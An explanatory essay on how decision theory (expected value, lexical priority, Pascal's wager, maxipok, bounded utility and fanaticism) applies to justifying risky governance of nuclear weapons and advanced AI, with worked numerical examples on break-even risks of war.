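# Bounded and unbounded stakes in justifying high-risk technology governance

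## What it means for stakes to be finite or unlimited

Some technologies could kill a large share of humanity if governments or companies mishandled them. Nuclear weapons are the oldest example, and many researchers now count advanced artificial intelligence (AI) as another. Governments try to reduce these dangers through treaties, inspections, export controls and sometimes military force. These policies are also dangerous, since a rival may cheat on a treaty and an attack on a weapons programme may start a war. When may a government accept a policy that could itself kill many people?

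Defenders of risky technology policies usually justify them in one of two ways. Some assign finite values to the harms on both sides and argue that the policy prevents more harm than it risks. Others hold that one outcome, usually human extinction, is so bad that preventing it would justify any sacrifice. Both arguments can support the same policy, but they differ on how much risk would be too much.

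### The policies at issue

In arms control agreements, rival states limit the weapons they hold, test or deploy. Each party accepts some chance that the other will cheat undetected, in return for limits on an arms race. New START, the treaty that capped the American and Russian nuclear arsenals, expired in February 2026. Nine states held 12,241 nuclear warheads in January 2025, 90% of them American or Russian, according to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (cited in Geo News, *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations*, 2026).

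Nonproliferation policy aims to stop more states from acquiring nuclear weapons. Its main instrument is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which dates from 1968 and took effect in 1970. Under the treaty's text (UNODA, *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*), states that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967 promise not to pass such weapons on, the other parties promise not to make or acquire them, and all promise to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. A party may leave on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests. Israel, India and Pakistan have never joined. In May 2026 the parties failed for the third time in a row to agree on a review of the treaty. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) blamed both the Iran war and the resistance of the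 five recognised nuclear-weapon states to serious disarmament talks.

The NPT also requires parties without nuclear weapons to accept safeguards, the inspections and accounting by which the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that no one diverts nuclear material to weapons. These checks have limits. In 2024 the IAEA applied safeguards in 190 states. Of these, 137 had accepted both a comprehensive agreement and an additional protocol, which gives inspectors wider access. The agency concluded that all nuclear material remained in peaceful use in 75 of those 137 states. For another 61, it could conclude this only about the material that the state had declared.

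Force is another instrument. A preventive attack aims to stop a rival from gaining a capability later, rather than to answer an imminent attack. In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites and destroyed much of the programme. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran tells U.N. nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026), inspectors have had no access to the bombed sites since, and the IAEA cannot verify the status of 972 pounds (about 440 kilograms) of uranium enriched to as much as 60%, a short technical step from weapons grade. Iran has told the agency that talks on resuming inspections cannot proceed while it remains under threat of attack. Any judgment about whether the bombing lowered the chance of an Iranian weapon has to weigh the damage to the facilities against the loss of inspections.

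Compute governance means controlling AI development through the specialised chips and data centres it needs. Proposals range from tracking chip sales to an international limit on the computing power anyone may use to train an AI system. Many of their advocates want to prevent or delay superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. A 2023 proposal by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky includes airstrikes on data centres that break the rules.

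### Probability, value and expected value

A probability is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how likely an outcome is, or how confident someone is that it will happen. A value is a number that measures how good or bad the outcome would be. Decision theorists usually call it a utility. The expected value of an option is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by that outcome's probability. A lottery ticket with a one-in-ten chance of $100 has an expected value of $10, even though it pays either $100 or nothing.

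The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on expected utility, *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, gives the example of a walker deciding whether to carry an umbrella when the chance of rain is 60%. Staying dry with free hands has a value of 10, staying dry while carrying the umbrella 5, and getting wet 0. The walker should take the umbrella, because carrying it yields 5 in any weather, while leaving it at home has an expected value of 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4.

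Changing the three values to 4, 2 and 8 keeps the outcomes in the same order from best to worst but reverses the advice, because leaving the umbrella at home now yields 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4, against 4 for taking it. Similarly, nearly everyone would rank human extinction as worse than a terrible war, but a government comparing the two risks also needs a view on how much worse it is.

### Four claims about a catastrophic loss

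People who argue that a catastrophe outweighs the cost of preventing it may mean any of four things, and the four have different consequences.

People who call stakes unlimited may mean that the loss would be very large. One example is the death of all 8 billion or so people now alive. The loss is much larger if we also count the people who would otherwise have been born later, but it can be finite in both cases. Stakes are finite when the worst outcome has a definite size, so that a large enough loss or risk on the other side can outweigh it.

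Calling stakes unlimited may mean that utility is unbounded, so that every outcome has a finite value but there is no upper or lower limit on those values. This claim is about the whole scale and leaves open where extinction falls on it. The St Petersburg gamble, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Normative Theories of Rational Choice: Rivals to Expected Utility* (2022), shows an odd consequence of having no upper limit. A player tosses a coin until it lands heads, and wins $2 if that takes one toss, $4 if it takes two, $8 if it takes three and so on. Each possible prize adds one dollar to the expected value (half of 2, a quarter of 4, an eighth of 8), and there are infinitely many possible prizes, so the expected value is infinite even though every prize is finite. People value extra money less as they grow richer, which can explain why nobody would pay a fortune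 to play, but the problem returns if the prizes double in value instead of in dollars. Some philosophers therefore prefer bounded utility, which sets upper and lower limits on the value of any outcome. Unbounded utility can also lead to fanaticism, the view that a tiny probability of a large enough value is better than a certain modest good.

People who call the stakes unlimited may mean that the loss is infinite. An infinite loss is greater than every finite one, so any positive probability of it outweighs any finite loss. Pascal's wager, the seventeenth-century argument that even a small chance of eternal life is worth any earthly sacrifice, has this form. The philosophers Beckstead and Thomas also distinguish infinite payoffs, which they associate with the wager, from unbounded payoffs, which they associate with the St Petersburg gamble.

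An infinite loss conflicts with continuity, one of the axioms from which mathematicians derive the rule of maximising expected value. Continuity requires that, for any good, middling and terrible outcomes, there is some probability at which a person would be indifferent between the middling outcome for certain and a gamble between the other two. Most people behave this way even when the terrible outcome is their own death, for example when they cross a busy road to buy coffee. If extinction is infinitely bad, no gamble with any chance of it can be as good as a tolerable outcome without it.

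Calling a loss unlimited may also mean that avoiding it has lexical priority, so that other goals only break ties, just as the second letter of a word affects its place in a dictionary only when the first letters match. Stefánsson's *A trilemma for the lexical utility model of the precautionary principle* gives an exact version, taken from work by Bartha, DesRoches and Steel. Each outcome receives two scores. The first is −1 if the outcome is catastrophic and 0 if it is not, and the second records ordinary costs and benefits. The expected value of the first score is therefore minus the probability of catastrophe. A decision-maker picks the option with the lower probability of catastrophe and looks at the second score only if the probabilities are equal. This rule violates continuity, as an infinite loss does, but it contains no infinite number.

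### A worked example

In a hypothetical example, a policy cuts the chance of a catastrophe that would kill all 8 billion people from 5% to 4%, which avoids 0.01 × 8 billion = 80 million expected deaths. The policy also has a probability q of causing a war that would kill 2 billion people, which adds q × 2 billion expected deaths.

A policy's break-even risk is the probability of causing harm at which its expected harm equals its expected benefit. Here it is 80 million divided by 2 billion, or q = 4%. The policy saves lives on average only if its risk of starting the war is below that figure. At break-even, the policy is four times as likely to start the war as to prevent the catastrophe, and the expected harm and benefit are equal only because the catastrophe would kill four times as many people. This calculation ignores the small chance that war and catastrophe both happen. It also gives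 a death the government causes the same weight as a death it fails to prevent, which many people would dispute.

Suppose next that extinction is an infinite loss, while the war leaves 6 billion survivors and so counts as a finite one. The policy prevents extinction in one case out of a hundred, and 1% of an infinite gain is still infinite. The war would kill at most 2 billion people, so the policy comes out ahead even if war is certain, and q no longer has an upper limit.

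This result depends on how the government compares the options. If it totals each one separately, the expected loss is infinite both without the policy (5% of infinity) and with it (4% of infinity), and ordinary arithmetic cannot rank the two. To favour the policy, it must compare the options case by case and cancel the cases in which the policy makes no difference. The philosopher Mark Colyvan has proposed a rule that works this way, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents it as a remedy for unbounded values and does not extend it to infinite ones.

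Comparing case by case also fails if the war could cause extinction. If one such war in ten would kill everyone, the policy brings an infinite gain in some cases and an infinite loss in others, and infinity minus infinity is undefined. A smaller q does not help, because any positive chance of extinction through war has the same effect. This is a serious problem for the infinite argument, since it is hard to name a war on that scale with exactly zero chance of extinction. Tarsney and Wilkinson (2023), in *Longtermism in an Infinite World*, describe a more general version of this problem, in which many theories that would support caring about the far future seem to imply that no available action is better than any other if the future contains infinite value.

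Lexical priority avoids the breakdown because it compares probabilities of extinction, which are ordinary numbers. The probability is 5% without the policy and 4% plus a tenth of q with it, where q is the risk of war, so the policy wins as long as q is below 10%. Counting deaths on the same facts lowers that limit to about 3.1%, because the average war now kills 2.6 billion people (2 billion in nine cases and 8 billion in the tenth). Lexical priority therefore permits more than three times as much risk of war as counting deaths does, even though it sounds like extreme caution about extinction.

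The lexical verdict also depends on what counts as a catastrophe. If any event that kills a billion people is a catastrophe, then the war is one too, and the policy passes only if 4% plus q is less than 5%. The limit on q drops from 10% to 1%. Stefánsson objects to this sensitivity with a case from public health. A government is ready to avoid a lockdown to protect the economy, because its experts agree that the number of patients in intensive care will stay one below the catastrophic level. Then the least trustworthy expert predicts one more patient. Because there is some chance that he is right, the lexical rule now implies that no economic gain, however large, can justify staying open. Stefánsson argues that making the threshold vague does not solve the problem, because it leads either to circular choices or to situations in which every option is forbidden. He grants for the sake of argument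 that extinction may be different, since humanity either survives or does not. That makes extinction the most favourable case for lexical priority, but a policy-maker who gives it that priority must accept a war that kills billions in exchange for any reduction in the chance of extinction, however slight.

### What finite stakes leave open

Whether finite stakes favour caution or bold action depends on how a policy's risk compares with the break-even risk. If the break-even risk is 4%, a policy with a 3% chance of war passes and one with a 5% chance fails. Small changes in the facts change the break-even risk substantially, as the table shows.

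| Change to the example | Expected deaths avoided | Break-even risk of war |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80 million | 4% |
| The policy is half as effective (5% to 4.5%) | 40 million | 2% |
| The catastrophe is ten times less likely (0.5% to 0.4%) | 8 million | 0.4% |
| The war would kill 200 million people | 80 million | 40% |
| A peaceful policy would already cut the risk to 4.2% | 16 million | 0.8% |

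The last row is easy to overlook. If inspections or export controls could achieve most of the reduction without any risk of war, the benefit of the risky policy is only the 0.2 percentage points it adds.

A very large finite loss can justify as much risk as an infinite one. A government that counts future generations might judge extinction to be 100 times as bad as the war, which would raise the break-even risk to 100%. But when the loss is finite, the break-even risk still depends on how much the policy reduces the chance of extinction. If the reduction is only a hundredth of a percentage point, the break-even risk is 1%. With an infinite loss, the size of the reduction makes no difference.

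All of this requires probabilities that nobody can measure well. Bartha and DesRoches defend lexical priority partly because a simpler rule may do better in practice when the probabilities are too uncertain for a standard calculation and someone still has to act. This defence has some force, because the lexical rule requires less information. Applying it doesn't require an estimate of how bad a nuclear war would be. But it does require knowing whether a policy raises or lowers the total chance of extinction, which is often disputed when the policy might start such a war.

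Legal arguments for precaution meet the same difficulty. In *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue that states have a duty under international law to reduce the risk of human extinction from AI. They base this duty on the size of the harm and on a probability that, by their account, experts generally agree is above zero. They rely on the precautionary principle, which in the 1992 Rio Declaration forbids states to use scientific uncertainty as a reason for postponing "cost-effective measures", so states must still compare costs. The size of the harm and a non-zero probability may be enough to justify cheap precautions, but they do not determine how much danger a state may create to reduce the risk. That depends partly on the size of the reduction, since lowering the chance of extinction by one percentage point avoids 80 million expected deaths among people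 now alive, while lowering it by one in a billion avoids eight.

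## Infinite value in decision theory and nuclear deterrence

The best-known argument from infinite value is the wager of the French mathematician Blaise Pascal. He argued that someone who is unsure whether God exists should try to believe, because belief offers a chance of infinite happiness for a finite sacrifice. Philosophers have found several faults in this argument, and most of these faults also apply to the claim that human extinction is infinitely bad.

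### Pascal's wager

Hájek (2003), in *Waging War on Pascal's Wager*, reconstructs the argument from three premises. The first is that rationality requires a person to give God's existence some positive probability. The second is that the possible outcomes have the values in the table, where a, b and c are any finite numbers. The third is that rationality requires choosing the act with the highest expected value, when there is one.

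| | God exists | God does not exist |
|---|---|---|
| Wager for God | ∞ | a |
| Wager against God | b | c |

Wagering for God means adopting a way of life that fosters belief, since people cannot believe at will.

Suppose that the probability of God's existence is one in a million. The expected value of wagering for God is then 0.000001 × ∞ + 0.999999 × a. This is infinite, because a millionth of infinity is still infinite and adding a finite number doesn't change that. The expected value of wagering against God is 0.000001 × b + 0.999999 × c, which is finite. Wagering for God therefore has the higher expected value, and would even if the probability were one in a trillion.

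If a government counts extinction as an infinite loss, the same reasoning would justify accepting any finite loss in exchange for complete protection from a dangerous technology. This holds only if the protection reduces the risk to exactly zero and carries no chance of extinction itself.

### Why every option ties

Most critics of the wager reject one of its premises, but Hájek, building on earlier work by Richard Jeffrey and Antony Duff, argues that the conclusion would not follow even if all three were true. A person could toss a coin and wager for God only if it lands heads. The expected value of this plan is half of infinity plus half of something finite, which is still infinite. Wagering for God only if a die lands on six also has infinite expected value, since a sixth of infinity is infinite. So does going for a beer, because the drinker might end up wagering for God anyway. Hájek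 concludes that every act open to a rational person has the same infinite expected value, which would make practical reasoning useless.

If extinction counts as an infinite loss, all policy options tie, because no real option reduces the chance of extinction to zero. Many philosophers hold that a rational person gives probability zero only to contradictions, and extinction is not a contradiction under any policy. Every option therefore has an infinite expected loss, so an arms race that raises the risk to 90% ties with a treaty that lowers it. The size of the probability makes no difference, which made the infinite argument seem powerful but also means that it gives a government no reason to reduce the risk.

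The philosopher George Schlesinger proposed that people break the tie by choosing the option with the best chance of the prize. Hájek finds this rule plausible at first sight, but it is an additional premise that Pascal never stated, and in the policy case the ranking of the options depends entirely on it.

### Rival infinities and the precautionary principle

A second objection, which goes back to the philosopher Denis Diderot, is that there may be more than one god to consider. Some possible god might reward only unbelievers. If that god has any positive probability, wagering against Pascal's God also has infinite expected value, and the two wagers tie. An infinite reward could also come from something other than a god. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Pascal's Wager* mention machines that would give infinite pleasure to anyone, whatever they believed.

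Turner and Hartzell (2004), in *The Lack of Clarity in the Precautionary Principle*, report that the philosopher Neil Manson used this objection against the strongest form of the precautionary principle, which he called the catastrophe principle. Manson held that every version of the precautionary principle has three parts: a kind of damage, a standard of knowledge about whether an activity will cause it, and a remedy. In the catastrophe principle, the damage is catastrophic and the standard of knowledge is as weak as it can be, since the catastrophe only has to be possible for all anyone knows. Manson argued that, for all anyone knows, the remedy might also lead to catastrophe in the long run. A ban on a new technology might deprive people of the one tool that could have stopped a later plague, so the principle would require both the ban and precautions against it.

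Raising the standard of knowledge avoids this problem, because far-fetched dangers no longer count. But Turner and Hartzell point out that the more evidence a principle requires before anyone acts, the less it applies to the uncertain cases for which people wanted it. In *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle*, Stefánsson (2018) proves impossibility results for two formulations of the principle, which show how hard it is to combine either formulation with any trade-off between catastrophic risks and ordinary goods. More moderate versions weigh costs, so they belong with cost-benefit analysis.

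An option that carries both an infinite gain and an infinite loss has an undefined expected value, so it is neither better than, worse than nor equal to any other option. This is a worse problem than a tie, in which the two options are equally good.

An expected value can be undefined even when every possible outcome is finite. Wilkinson (2026), in *The Unexpected Value of the Future*, describes a gamble called the Agnesi game, in which every payoff is finite and gains are exactly as likely as losses of the same size. Very large payoffs are unlikely, but their probability falls too slowly as they grow. The gains alone therefore contribute plus infinity to the expected value and the losses alone contribute minus infinity, so the total is undefined. Any option that includes some chance of such a gamble also has an undefined expected value. Wilkinson argues that the far future may be a gamble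 of this kind, since civilisation might spread into ever more isolated settlements and no one knows whether life in them would be good or bad on average. He thinks a stronger version of expected value theory may still rank the options.

### The nuclear debate

The claim that extinction is an infinite loss became prominent in the nuclear debate of the 1980s. In *The fate of the Earth*, the American writer Jonathan Schell (1982) accepted that nobody knew whether a nuclear war would end the human species, but argued that this uncertainty makes no moral difference. The risk might be fractional, he wrote, but the stake is infinite, and "a fraction of infinity is still infinity". He concluded that people have no right to gamble with extinction and must treat its possibility as if it were a certainty.

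Schell's argument is Pascal's wager with an infinite loss in place of an infinite prize, so Hájek's objection applies to it too. Suppose that keeping nuclear arsenals carries a 2% risk of extinction, while disarmament carries a 1% risk because states might secretly rearm and then fight. Since 1% of an infinite loss is as large as 2% of it, the calculation gives no reason to prefer disarmament. Likewise, if a possibility of extinction is morally the same as a certainty, halving the probability achieves nothing. Schell's argument could condemn nuclear weapons only if some alternative had no risk of extinction, but disarmament would leave some risk because people who know how to build the weapons can always build them again.

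Schell called his comparison with infinity an analogy, so it may be fairer to read him as giving extinction priority over every smaller loss. Martin (1983), in *The fate of extinction arguments*, likewise summarises him as holding that extinction matters immeasurably more than even the largest massacre that leaves survivors. On that reading, disarmament is the better choice in the example because it carries a lower risk of extinction. But if deterrence carried the lower risk, the same reasoning would support keeping the weapons.

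The philosopher Gregory Kavka defended a more limited rule in his work on deterrence in the 1980s. He considered a state that must either keep its nuclear weapons, which risks nuclear war, or disarm alone, which risks domination by an armed rival. The maximin rule, which picks the option whose worst outcome is least bad, favours disarmament because nuclear war is worse than domination. Kavka's rule, the disaster avoidance principle, instead picks the option with the lower probability of any disaster. He thought a disarmed United States would be more likely to suffer domination than an armed one would be to suffer nuclear war, so his principle favoured deterrence.

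Kavka set strict conditions on this principle. It applies when people can rank the probabilities and the outcomes but cannot put reliable numbers on them. The two disasters must be of roughly the same order of magnitude, and other differences between the outcomes must be small in comparison. The chance of the greater disaster must not be high, nor nearly equal to the chance of the lesser one.

An example shows why the sizes have to be similar. Suppose deterrence has a 2% chance of war and disarmament a 10% chance of domination. If war is three times as bad as domination, the expected harms are 2 × 3 = 6 for deterrence and 10 × 1 = 10 for disarmament, so choosing the less likely disaster also minimises expected harm. If war is a hundred times as bad, the expected harms are 200 and 10, and following the principle means choosing the far more harmful option. Schell's view that extinction is immeasurably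 worse than any other disaster therefore rules out Kavka's defence of deterrence wherever war might end humanity and domination would not.

### Numbers that can tell infinite losses apart

Several philosophers have tried to keep infinite value while removing the ties. One method is to use a larger number system, such as John Conway's surreal numbers. These include an infinite number, ω (omega), that obeys ordinary arithmetic, so half of ω is smaller than ω and larger than a sixth of it. Hájek shows that the wager becomes valid if salvation is worth ω. The coin toss is then worth about half as much as wagering outright, and the best choice is the one that makes salvation most likely.

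If extinction is a loss of ω, cutting its probability from 5% to 4% avoids an expected loss of 0.01 × ω, which is infinite and so outweighs any finite sacrifice. The same is true of a cut of one in a billion. Only a cut smaller than every positive real number could fail to justify a finite sacrifice. Conway's system includes such infinitesimals, and multiplying ω by 1/ω gives just 1, but actual estimates of risk are not infinitesimal.

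Lehmann's *Expected Qualitative Utility Maximization* uses a related number system and defends the preferences behind it. His example is a patient who will die within weeks unless surgeons operate. The operation may give the patient a long and happy life or cause immediate death. Standard theory implies that the patient should refuse if the chance of success is low enough. Lehmann argues that a patient who would accept any positive chance of success is not irrational, because a long life may matter infinitely more to that patient than a few weeks.

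Lehmann's rule also ignores any difference that is infinitely small relative to the whole, much as someone who buys a lottery ticket for the main prize may not care whether there is a consolation prize. If human survival has infinite value, two policies with the same chance of survival are equally good under the rule, even if one kills a billion people. A lexical rule would at least break the tie in favour of the policy with fewer deaths.

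In *Taking stock of infinite value*, Bartha (2007) keeps the infinite prize but replaces utilities with relative utilities, which are ratios between the values of options. With not wagering as the baseline, tossing a coin to decide whether to wager for God is worth half as much as wagering outright, so the two options no longer tie.

Hájek also constructs a lexical version that uses a heavenly value and an earthly value where the rule Stefánsson criticises uses two scores.

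These repairs do rank policies. The table compares them on three hypothetical options. Its last row shows expected deaths among the 8 billion people now alive. Doing nothing leaves a 5% chance of extinction. A strong policy lowers it to 4%, and a weak policy lowers it by one in a billion. Either policy would certainly kill a billion people.

| How extinction counts | Ranking of the options |
|---|---|
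| Ordinary infinite loss | All three tie |
| Loss of ω, or lexical priority | Strong policy, weak policy, doing nothing |
| 8 billion deaths | Doing nothing (0.4 billion expected deaths), strong policy (1.28 billion), weak policy (1.35 billion) |

If extinction has a loss of ω, or preventing it has lexical priority, the ranking of policies depends only on the probability of extinction. Even the weak policy, which sacrifices a billion people for almost no protection, then ranks above doing nothing.

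Hájek himself rejects the repairs as defences of Pascal. Salvation was supposed to be the best possible thing, but if it is worth ω, something worth ω + 1 would be better, and something worth ω² would be infinitely better. A government need not treat extinction as the worst possible outcome, but it still faces the problem of larger infinities. Some people regard a future of endless, universal suffering as far worse than extinction. If extinction is a loss of ω and such a future is a loss of ω², then even the slightest reduction in the chance of that future would justify certain extinction.

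His last repair makes the value of salvation finite, but so large that even the most sceptical person who gives God's existence a positive probability should wager. The policy equivalent is a finite loss large enough to justify a precaution even on the lowest estimate of its benefit. If a precaution causes a million deaths, and the most sceptical estimate is that it cuts the risk of extinction by one in a million, then it is justified only if extinction is at least as bad as a trillion deaths. That is more than a hundred times the number of people now alive, so the argument would have to count future generations.

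### Infinite futures

Infinite value also arises without anyone assigning it to extinction. Some leading cosmological theories imply that the universe contains infinitely many places where valuable things happen. If the universe's total value is infinite, adding or removing finitely many good lives does not change the total.

Tarsney and Wilkinson propose to compare two outcomes by adding up the differences between them instead of comparing their totals. Imagine two worlds with the same infinite population, in which all but three people are as well off in one world as in the other. In the first world the three have welfare of 0, 1 and 1, and in the second they have 1, 0 and 0. Both totals are infinite, but the differences are −1, 1 and 1, which add up to 1, so the first world is better. For risky options, a similar rule compares the probability of each level of welfare for each person. Both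 rules apply only when the sum doesn't depend on the order of adding.

The first rule holds in almost every theory of infinite worlds that Tarsney and Wilkinson survey, though they acknowledge that all such theories have some counterintuitive implications. The main practical result is that people who can predictably affect only a finite part of an infinite universe may ignore the rest. The stakes of their decisions are then finite, and an infinite universe gives them no reason to treat extinction as an infinite loss. If their actions could have predictable infinite effects, those effects would still outweigh everything else.

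### Maximising the probability of an acceptable outcome

The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed a rule, maxipok, that resembles lexical priority but does not involve infinite value. Under maxipok, people pursuing the impartial good should maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", which is any outcome without an existential catastrophe. An existential catastrophe is the premature extinction of intelligent life that began on Earth, or the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential. Maxipok ranks options only by the probability of avoiding such a catastrophe, so it gives no weight to lesser harms.

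*Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), a paper from the research organisation Forethought, criticises maxipok with an example in which terrorists with advanced bioweapons have a 1% chance of killing everyone this century. A strong world government would remove this risk but would also entrench authoritarian control and permanently make the future 5% less valuable.

If a future is worth 100 without the government and 95 with it, and extinction is worth 0, the expected value is 0.99 × 100 = 99 without the government and 1 × 95 = 95 with it. The extra safety adds 1 and the loss of freedom and diversity subtracts 5. Under maxipok, the government is still the better choice, and would be even if it reduced the risk by only one in a billion.

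Maxipok would be good advice if almost every possible future were either close to worthless or close to some very high value, an assumption the Forethought paper calls Dichotomy. Reducing existential risk would then be the only way to make a large difference. The paper considers three arguments for Dichotomy.

One argument is that any reasonably good civilisation will eventually discover what is best and move towards it. The paper replies that a dictator might learn what is good and not care, or might avoid moral arguments that could change his mind. Another argument is that value has an upper limit which most surviving civilisations would approach. The paper replies that even if value has an upper limit, badness may have no matching lower limit, so bad futures could still differ greatly in value. The last argument is that the best use of resources may be so much better than any other that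 only futures devoted to it have much value. The paper takes no position on this claim, but points out that different groups might divide up the resources of space. If one group controlled 30% and used it in the best way, the future would have roughly 30% of its possible value, which is neither high nor close to zero.

Defenders of maxipok can reply that Bostrom offered it only as a rule of thumb. He wrote that the concept of existential risk is most useful when likely futures divide sharply into very good and very bad ones, and less useful when they vary continuously. He also thought that extinction fits this sharp division well, and that many sufficiently good civilisations would improve towards the best course over time.

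This reply answers the charge that maxipok, like any rule of thumb, sometimes gives bad advice. The rule is reasonable for choosing between research projects or safety measures whose other effects are small. But because maxipok ignores those other effects, it cannot justify a policy whose opponents object to them, as when the policy would bring a war or a permanent loss of freedom. A government that wants to defend such a policy has to estimate how bad those effects would be.

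## Very large finite stakes and very small probabilities

A finite loss can be so large that it has almost the same effect on a decision as an infinite one. The best-known example is Bostrom's estimate that a civilisation originating on Earth could support the equivalent of 10^52 human lives. The estimate assumes that our descendants settle most of the reachable universe and that most of these lives run on computers. In *Exceeding Expectations*, Tarsney (2019) quotes the conclusion Bostrom drew from this figure and suggests that even hardened utilitarians may find it troubling.

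### Multiplying by 10^52

Suppose the estimate of 10^52 future lives has only a 1% chance of being right, and count no future lives if it is wrong. The expected number of future lives is 0.01 × 10^52 = 10^50. Now suppose a policy lowers the chance of extinction by a billionth of a billionth of one percentage point, or 10^-20. The expected gain is 10^-20 × 10^50 = 10^30 lives. Bostrom put the gain at a hundred billion times a billion lives, or 10^20. This is less than these assumptions imply, but both figures far exceed the 8 billion people now alive.

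On these numbers, a war certain to kill 2 billion people would be worth fighting if it lowered the chance of extinction by more than 2 in 10^41, an effect too small for any evidence to establish.

The calculation gives a definite limit only when the war could itself cause extinction. If one such war in ten would kill everyone, and the policy otherwise cuts the risk of extinction by one percentage point, the break-even risk of war is 10%. Lexical priority gave the same limit for this case, because 2 billion deaths are negligible next to 10^50.

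### Why unbounded utility causes trouble

Bostrom's calculation treats value as proportional to the number of lives, with no upper limit. A large enough prize can therefore make up for any probability, however small. The St Petersburg gamble, whose expected value is infinite although every prize is finite, shows that unbounded value can lead to contradictory preferences.

Two separate St Petersburg games are played, one with a red coin and one with a blue coin. The blue game pays one extra unit of utility however the coin falls. Any result of the blue game is finite, so a player who had seen it would always swap it for an unplayed red game. This suggests the red game is at least as good as the blue one. But the blue game offers the same chances as the red game plus a bonus, so it must be better.

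*A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) shows that the problem arises for anyone who thinks a large enough prize can justify any risk, whether or not they add up expected utilities. For any first prize, such a person must accept that there is a second so good that a 1/2 chance of it is better than the first for certain. There is also a third so good that a 1/4 chance of it is better than the second for certain, and so on. A gamble that offers all the later prizes, with chances of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, is better than each of its possible results.

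In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage derived the rule of maximising expected utility from a set of axioms about rational preference. Under one axiom, roughly, an option that is better than every possible result of another is at least as good as that other option. The two coin games violate this axiom, and the mathematician Peter Fishburn later proved that anyone who satisfies all of Savage's axioms must have bounded utility.

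Savage also required people to rank options with infinitely many possible outcomes. A defender of unbounded utility can reject that requirement, since nobody can ever offer a true St Petersburg game. Other axioms, which cover only gambles with finitely many outcomes, allow utility to be unbounded.

### Choices near a ceiling or a floor

Bounded utility blocks the argument from 10^52 lives if a much smaller population already comes close to the ceiling. But it leads to strange choices near the limits. Beckstead and Thomas suppose that 10^10 extra years of happy life would bring a person very close to the ceiling. The person is offered two bets on a fair coin. The first gives 10^10 happy years on heads and an hour of misery on tails. The second gives 10^80 happy years on heads and an hour and one second of misery on tails. Because the additional years add almost no utility, under bounded utility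 the person should take the first bet to avoid a possible extra second of misery.

A floor on utility instead encourages gambling. Suppose that peace has a utility of 0, the death of 4 billion people −98 and extinction −99.9, with a floor at −100. A government must choose between a war that will certainly kill 4 billion people and a gamble with a 97% chance of extinction and a 3% chance of peace. The gamble has an expected utility of 0.97 × −99.9 = −96.9, which is higher than −98, so a government that maximizes expected utility should risk extinction. Beckstead and Thomas consider this risk-taking near a floor even less plausible than the extreme caution near a ceiling.

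A ceiling on utility also doesn't always stop tiny changes in extinction risk from dominating a decision. If humanity is likely to survive and flourish, the future is probably close to the ceiling already. Curing a disease then adds very little utility, perhaps less than cutting the chance of losing that future by one in a billion would.

### A chain of gambles

Most people want to avoid both obsession with tiny probabilities and extreme caution. Beckstead and Thomas show how hard this is with a story about a dying person who holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers a series of trades, each of which multiplies the number of years by ten and the chance of getting them by 0.999.

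| Trades accepted | Happy years on the ticket | Chance of getting them |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100% |
| 1 | 10 | 99.9% |
| 2 | 100 | 99.8% |
| 1,000 | 10^1,000 | 37% |
| 10,000 | 10^10,000 | about 1 in 22,000 |
| 50,000 | 10^50,000 | less than 1 in 10^21 |

Each trade looks excellent, but someone who accepts all 50,000 will almost certainly die that night.

Beckstead and Thomas prove that every theory of risky choice must be at least one of three things: reckless, timid or non-transitive. On a reckless theory, one should give up any certain good for a tiny enough chance of a large enough one, which is essentially fanaticism. On a timid theory, one should refuse some trade along the way, however large the devil makes the prize. On a non-transitive theory, every ticket is better than the one before it, but the last is not better than the first. A person with such preferences might pay to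 exchange the last ticket for the first and then accept the whole chain again.

A raffle example challenges timidity, which may look like the sensible choice. The raffle has a 10% chance of winning, and a win saves 1,000 lives. An engineer offers to change the rescue system so that a win saves 10,000 lives 99% of the time and 999 lives the other 1%. That is surely an improvement. A further change raises the usual number to 100,000 and lowers the number in the rare failures to 998. After 1,000 such changes, the raffle has a 9.9% chance of saving 10^1003 lives and otherwise saves nobody. If every change was an improvement, the final raffle is better than the original. On some timid theories, however, it is no better, because the chance of saving anyone has fallen from 10% to 9.9%.

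### The argument over fanaticism

*In Defense of Fanaticism* (Wilkinson, 2022) accepts the reckless option. Its main example is a donor who could spend $2,000 on bednets that will certainly save one person from malaria. The donor could instead fund speculative physics that has a minute chance of enabling an enormous number of blissful lives to run on computers in the distant future. A fanatic would fund the physics, however small the chance, if enough lives were at stake.

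Wilkinson admits that this is counterintuitive, but argues that intuitions about small probabilities are unreliable. In one experiment, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a 1-in-100 chance of a false match as on evidence with a 1-in-1,000,000 chance. In another, people would pay nothing to insure against a 1% chance of a catastrophic loss.

He also argues that anyone who rejects fanaticism must let their decisions depend on unrelated events, even ones in ancient Egypt. Beckstead and Thomas give a version of this argument set in space. Suppose one project has a tiny chance of creating some number of good lives, and a second has a trillion times the chance of creating a trillion times as many. The second seems obviously better. Now suppose that, in exactly the cases where the second project would succeed, a distant galaxy will contain as many good lives as the first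 project could create.

If we count lives across the whole universe, the first project now slightly raises the chance that at least that many lives exist. The second leaves this chance unchanged, but vastly increases the number of lives in cases where at least that many would exist anyway. In some cases of this form, a timid theory must deny that the second project is better, even though neither project affects the galaxy. According to Wilkinson, opponents of fanaticism must also often decline to adopt a ranking of options that they already know they would accept if they learned more.

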